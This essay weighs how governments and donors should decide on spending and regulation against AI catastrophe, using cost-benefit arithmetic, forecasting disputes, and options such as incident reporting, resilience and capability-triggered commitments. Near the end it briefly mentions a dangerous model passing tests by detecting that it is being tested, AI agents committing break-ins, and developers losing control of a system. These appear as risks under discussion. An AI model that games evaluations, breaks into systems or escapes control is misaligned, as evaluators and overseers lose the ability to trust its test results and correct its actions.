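A forecast of catastrophe already allows for what people will do to prevent it. A reader commenting on *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gave the example of a large asteroid heading for the Earth. If people were certain to deflect it, the probability of extinction would be about zero, but that would be no reason to cancel the mission. For asteroids, we can estimate the danger if nobody acts. The reader thought that no such baseline exists for AI, because companies work on controlling their systems as a normal part of making a good product.

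A decision should therefore depend on this difference:

change in risk = chance of catastrophe if you don't act − chance if you do

A single donor can lower the risk only slightly, even if the risk is large. Suppose a research programme costing $10 billion would lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point, and each dollar contributes equally. A donation of $5,000 then lowers the risk by 1 in 200 million. With 8 billion people alive, that saves 40 lives on average. If a health charity can save one life for the same money, the research is the better choice. If the programme would lower the risk by only a hundredth of a percentage point, the donation saves 0.4 lives on average and the health charity is the better choice. Whether the total risk is 5% or 50% matters to this comparison only if it affects how much the programme can achieve.

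In this example, a donor who applied threshold discounting with Buffon's or Condorcet's threshold would take a 5% danger seriously but ignore a change of 1 in 200 million.

A leading AI company can raise or lower the risk by much more. If five companies each account for a fifth of a 5% risk, one of them could lower the total by half a percentage point by halving its own share. That assumes its rivals don't respond by taking more risks, and the fear that they will is the usual reason companies give for not slowing down alone. Governments have less reason to worry about this because they can bind all the companies in their territory, at least until foreign competitors are involved.

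### The value of a small reduction in risk

Governments can justify spending on safety without counting the vast number of people who might live in the future, although many arguments for reducing existential risk rely on that number. American agencies value a "statistical life" at roughly $10 million, based on what people will pay to avoid small risks and how much extra pay they demand for dangerous jobs. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

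At that rate, removing a 1% risk of death is worth 0.01 × $10 million, or $100,000 per person. Spread over 20 years, this comes to $5,000 a year, about 6% of American income per head. A programme that removes only a tenth of the risk is worth a tenth as much.

The economist Charles Jones built this reasoning into a model in a March 2025 draft, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* He compared AI with COVID-19, which had a mortality risk of about 0.3% and led Americans to give up nearly 4% of a year's GDP. His baseline is a single 1% risk of extinction that arrives after ten years. Spending can eliminate at most half of it, and each year's worth of GDP halves the part that spending can still remove:

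remaining risk = 0.5% + 0.5% × (1/2)^(years of GDP spent)

Jones modeled the choice with no weight on future generations and still found it best to spend 15.8% of GDP every year on reducing the risk. He then ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions, including risks between 0% and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP across these runs. It was zero in about a third of them, mainly when the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it.

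The baseline result fails a simple check. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years adds up to 1.58 years of GDP, or about $134,000 a person. Under the formula, that spending lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million a life, the reduction is worth about $33,000, so people would be paying four times what they gain. The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. The model measures spending in units of ten years' income, so a life worth 180 years of income should be entered as 18 units, but the model uses 180.

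With consistent units, the first dollar spent in the baseline case buys about 40 cents' worth of safety, and the best amount to spend is zero. At a risk of 5%, the AI researchers' median estimate, it buys about $2 worth. The first dollar breaks even at a risk of about 2.5%, which is inside the range where experts disagree. But Jones was also very pessimistic about how much spending would reduce the risk. On his baseline figures, $400 billion would lower it by only about 0.005 percentage points.

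Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, assume that the same sum would achieve 20 times as much. They consider a ten-year package of American measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters, and project that it would cost less than $400 billion. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, and they think the package would lower the chance of one during the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. Their calculation has four steps:

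1. With fewer than 9 billion people in the world, a global catastrophe would kill each American with a probability of at least 5/9. Lowering its chance by 0.1 points lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves about 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
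4. If all the benefits arrive after ten years and each year's delay reduces their value by 7%, they are worth $646 billion today.

The package would therefore be worth its cost even with a low value for each life and a high discount rate. About 80% of the benefit would go to Americans already alive. Shulman and Thornley's own best guess is a reduction of 0.5 points, which would make the benefits more than five times the cost.

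The weak point is the estimate that the package would reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points. To support it, Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds like ours and to agree that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000. They have no measurements to back this up, but the package breaks even at about 0.06 points, so the estimate can be somewhat too high without changing the conclusion. Most of the money would go to pandemics, and up to $10 billion would go to AI safety and governance. By the same arithmetic, the AI spending would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. A government that followed Buffon's threshold would have to reject spending justified by such a small reduction.

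### Are the numbers too unreliable for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not base policy on probabilities of extinction. They say a forecaster can justify a number to a sceptic with records of similar events, as a car insurer does, or with a trusted theory. Astronomers can use both for asteroids, because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand how size relates to frequency. For AI there are no similar events and no such theory, so forecasters have only judgement. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero.

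Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record on other questions is a limited reason to trust one forecaster over another, because it would not reveal whether someone exaggerates small risks. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability, and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. If the two answer different questions, it would take about 100 million forecasts to tell reliably from their overall scores which was better.

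Overall scores are a poor test of whether a forecaster exaggerates small risks, though, because small risks hardly affect them. The exaggeration is much easier to detect by looking only at the events to which the forecaster gave a 1% chance. If 300 such events each had a one-in-a-million chance, almost certainly none would happen, whereas if 1% were right, there would be only about a 5% chance that none happened. The larger difficulty is that a forecaster who judges floods and coups well may judge AI badly, and no record of past forecasts can rule that out.

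Narayanan and Kapoor, like Sempere, suspect that selection has made the estimates too high. They think it affects forecasters too, because people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. This is a good reason to lower an estimate, but it doesn't show by how much. In a comment, Aryeh Englander objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor cannot be confident in their claim that restricting AI is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. He agreed that policies should do some good if the danger is negligible, but thought they should also do some good if it is high.

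Narayanan and Kapoor's strongest argument is that a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so anyone who wants to ban a product because of a 10% risk must be able to explain that figure. This is a reasonable standard for restrictions, but it is a weaker objection to spending on research, since governments routinely fund defence and public health programmes without an agreed probability for the disasters they guard against. Narayanan and Kapoor also don't object to private decision-makers using such forecasts, so their argument gives donors no reason to ignore the forecasts.

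Hickman, who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) that probabilities for unique events can be useful for policy. They are most useful when a decision has a clear break-even point. If a measure is worth taking whenever the risk exceeds 0.1%, it doesn't matter whether the risk is 0.4% or 50%. If the break-even point is 2.5%, as in the corrected version of Jones's baseline, the quality of the estimate matters a great deal.

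### Getting estimates from invented scenarios

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) suggests a way to improve the estimates. Carpenter and colleagues think the main obstacle is that analysts don't know which events need a probability. Someone who tests a new drug for liver damage knows what harm to look for, but nobody has yet imagined many of the harms AI could do. They divide events into those that have happened, those that people have only imagined, and those nobody has imagined. An analyst who relies on past losses alone counts only the first kind.

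Their model is terrorism insurance. The US government sends insurers detailed descriptions of hypothetical attacks. In one, a car bomb at a named street corner in Atlanta scatters radioactive caesium, and the description specifies the amount of explosive, the wind and the area affected. The insurers work out how much they would pay in claims.

For AI, one team would invent scenarios, and a separate team of underwriters, the people who assess risks for insurers, would estimate how often each might happen and how much damage it would do. Decision-makers would combine the results, and the teams would then start again with new scenarios. In the simplest version of the mathematics:

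expected loss per year = expected number of events per year × average loss per event

Suppose the underwriters estimate that an AI-assisted attack on hospitals has a 2% chance of happening each year and would cause an average loss of $30 billion. The expected loss is $600 million a year, so it would be worth spending up to that amount each year to prevent it.

Carpenter and colleagues want the two teams to be independent. This makes sense because a good story can easily raise people's estimates, as it may have done with the forecasters in Istanbul. The detail is still useful because it shows the underwriters what would be damaged and where someone could have intervened. But added detail also makes each scenario less probable, so the estimates mean little until someone adds up many scenarios without counting the same disaster twice.

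The procedure replaces one vague guess with many specific ones. Underwriters have no past claims for AI disasters, so Narayanan and Kapoor could object to their probabilities too. Underwriters' estimates of losses should be more reliable, because they know a lot about what hospitals and power grids are worth. The method therefore suits disasters of limited size, such as the $100 billion event that most forecasters expect by 2050. It is of little use for extinction, since the dispute there is entirely about the probability and the loss is obvious.

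### Acting without trusting the number

A decision-maker who doubts every estimate can still compare what different responses would cost if the feared scenario turned out to be false.

| Response | Main cost if the danger is not real |
|---|---|
| Research and testing | Money and talent that other causes could have used |
| Mandatory incident reports | Paperwork, and alarm over harmless events |
| Resilience | Small, if the measure also helps against ordinary dangers |
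| Commitments triggered by capabilities | Delays after false alarms |
| Limits on building or releasing AI | Lost benefits, and government powers that outlast the fear |

Research costs less than the other responses, and *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a longer paper by Narayanan and Kapoor, treats reducing uncertainty as a policy goal in itself. But evidence may arrive slowly. In a follow-up to its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together sceptics of AI risk and people who were worried about it, whose estimates differed by about 20 percentage points. They looked for questions about the next few years whose answers would bring the groups closer together. The best question they found would probably narrow the gap by only about one point. A study is therefore unlikely to settle the whole argument, but it can still change a decision if it tests whether a particular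 safeguard works.

Reporting laws produce evidence in the course of ordinary business. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours from January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). When companies disclosed break-ins by their AI agents in 2026, sceptics and worriers had the same facts to argue about. Reporting laws make such disclosures less dependent on a company's goodwill, but they cannot help if the first incident is a catastrophe that leaves no chance to respond.

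Resilience is the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call it the most neglected defence against AI risks and want to make it central. For example, Kapoor and Narayanan suggest in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that companies that make synthetic DNA could screen their orders better, and that governments could pay experts to find security flaws in hospitals, schools and power grids. The OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* (2026) adds protective equipment and indoor air cleaning, which would help against natural epidemics as well as engineered ones.

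This response depends least on believing in AI catastrophe. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Lowering the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, more than their pandemic measures would cost. Even someone who thinks AI catastrophe is impossible could support those measures. But precautions like these take money from other uses. A hospital that spends its budget on computer security has less to spend on nurses, and if nobody ever attacks it, its patients are worse off.

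Developers can delay expensive measures until there is a specific reason for them by committing to act only if a model shows certain capabilities. Holden Karnofsky, who had criticised the Singularity Institute in 2012, proposed such "if-then" commitments in 2024. As Carpenter and colleagues describe the idea, a developer might promise to shut down a model if tests showed that it could help someone make a biological weapon. The developer has to agree with others about which test results should count, but not about the probability of extinction.

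The quality of the tests then matters a lot. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 models are dangerous, and a test catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of safe models. It will catch 18 dangerous models, miss two, and flag 49 safe ones, so almost three-quarters of its alarms will be false. Pausing after every alarm is still worthwhile if one disaster would do more harm than about four pauses. But a company that has paused for several false alarms will be tempted to loosen the test, and a dangerous model that can detect testing might pass.

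Limits on building or releasing AI do the most harm if the danger is imaginary. Kapoor and Narayanan point to the US government's attempts to control encryption software, which officials feared would help criminals. Courts and later administrations rolled back the controls, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Kapoor and Narayanan also doubt that limits on access would work for long, because models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones. To delay access by more than a few months, a government would have to keep extending its control over what people may build and publish.

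Their argument is mainly about criminals and hostile states getting hold of dangerous tools. It is weaker when the danger is that a developer loses control of its own most advanced system, because a few months might then be enough to find a fault. Christiano thinks people should probably slow down now, until security and oversight are good enough for them to stop later if necessary. The experts on the LEAP panel thought there was an even chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

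At the value of a life used earlier, a slowdown that cost each American 1% of a year's income, or $850, would be worth it if it lowered each person's risk of death by roughly 1 in 12,000. If it also delayed medical advances that would have saved one American in 12,000, it would have to lower the risk by about 1 in 6,000.
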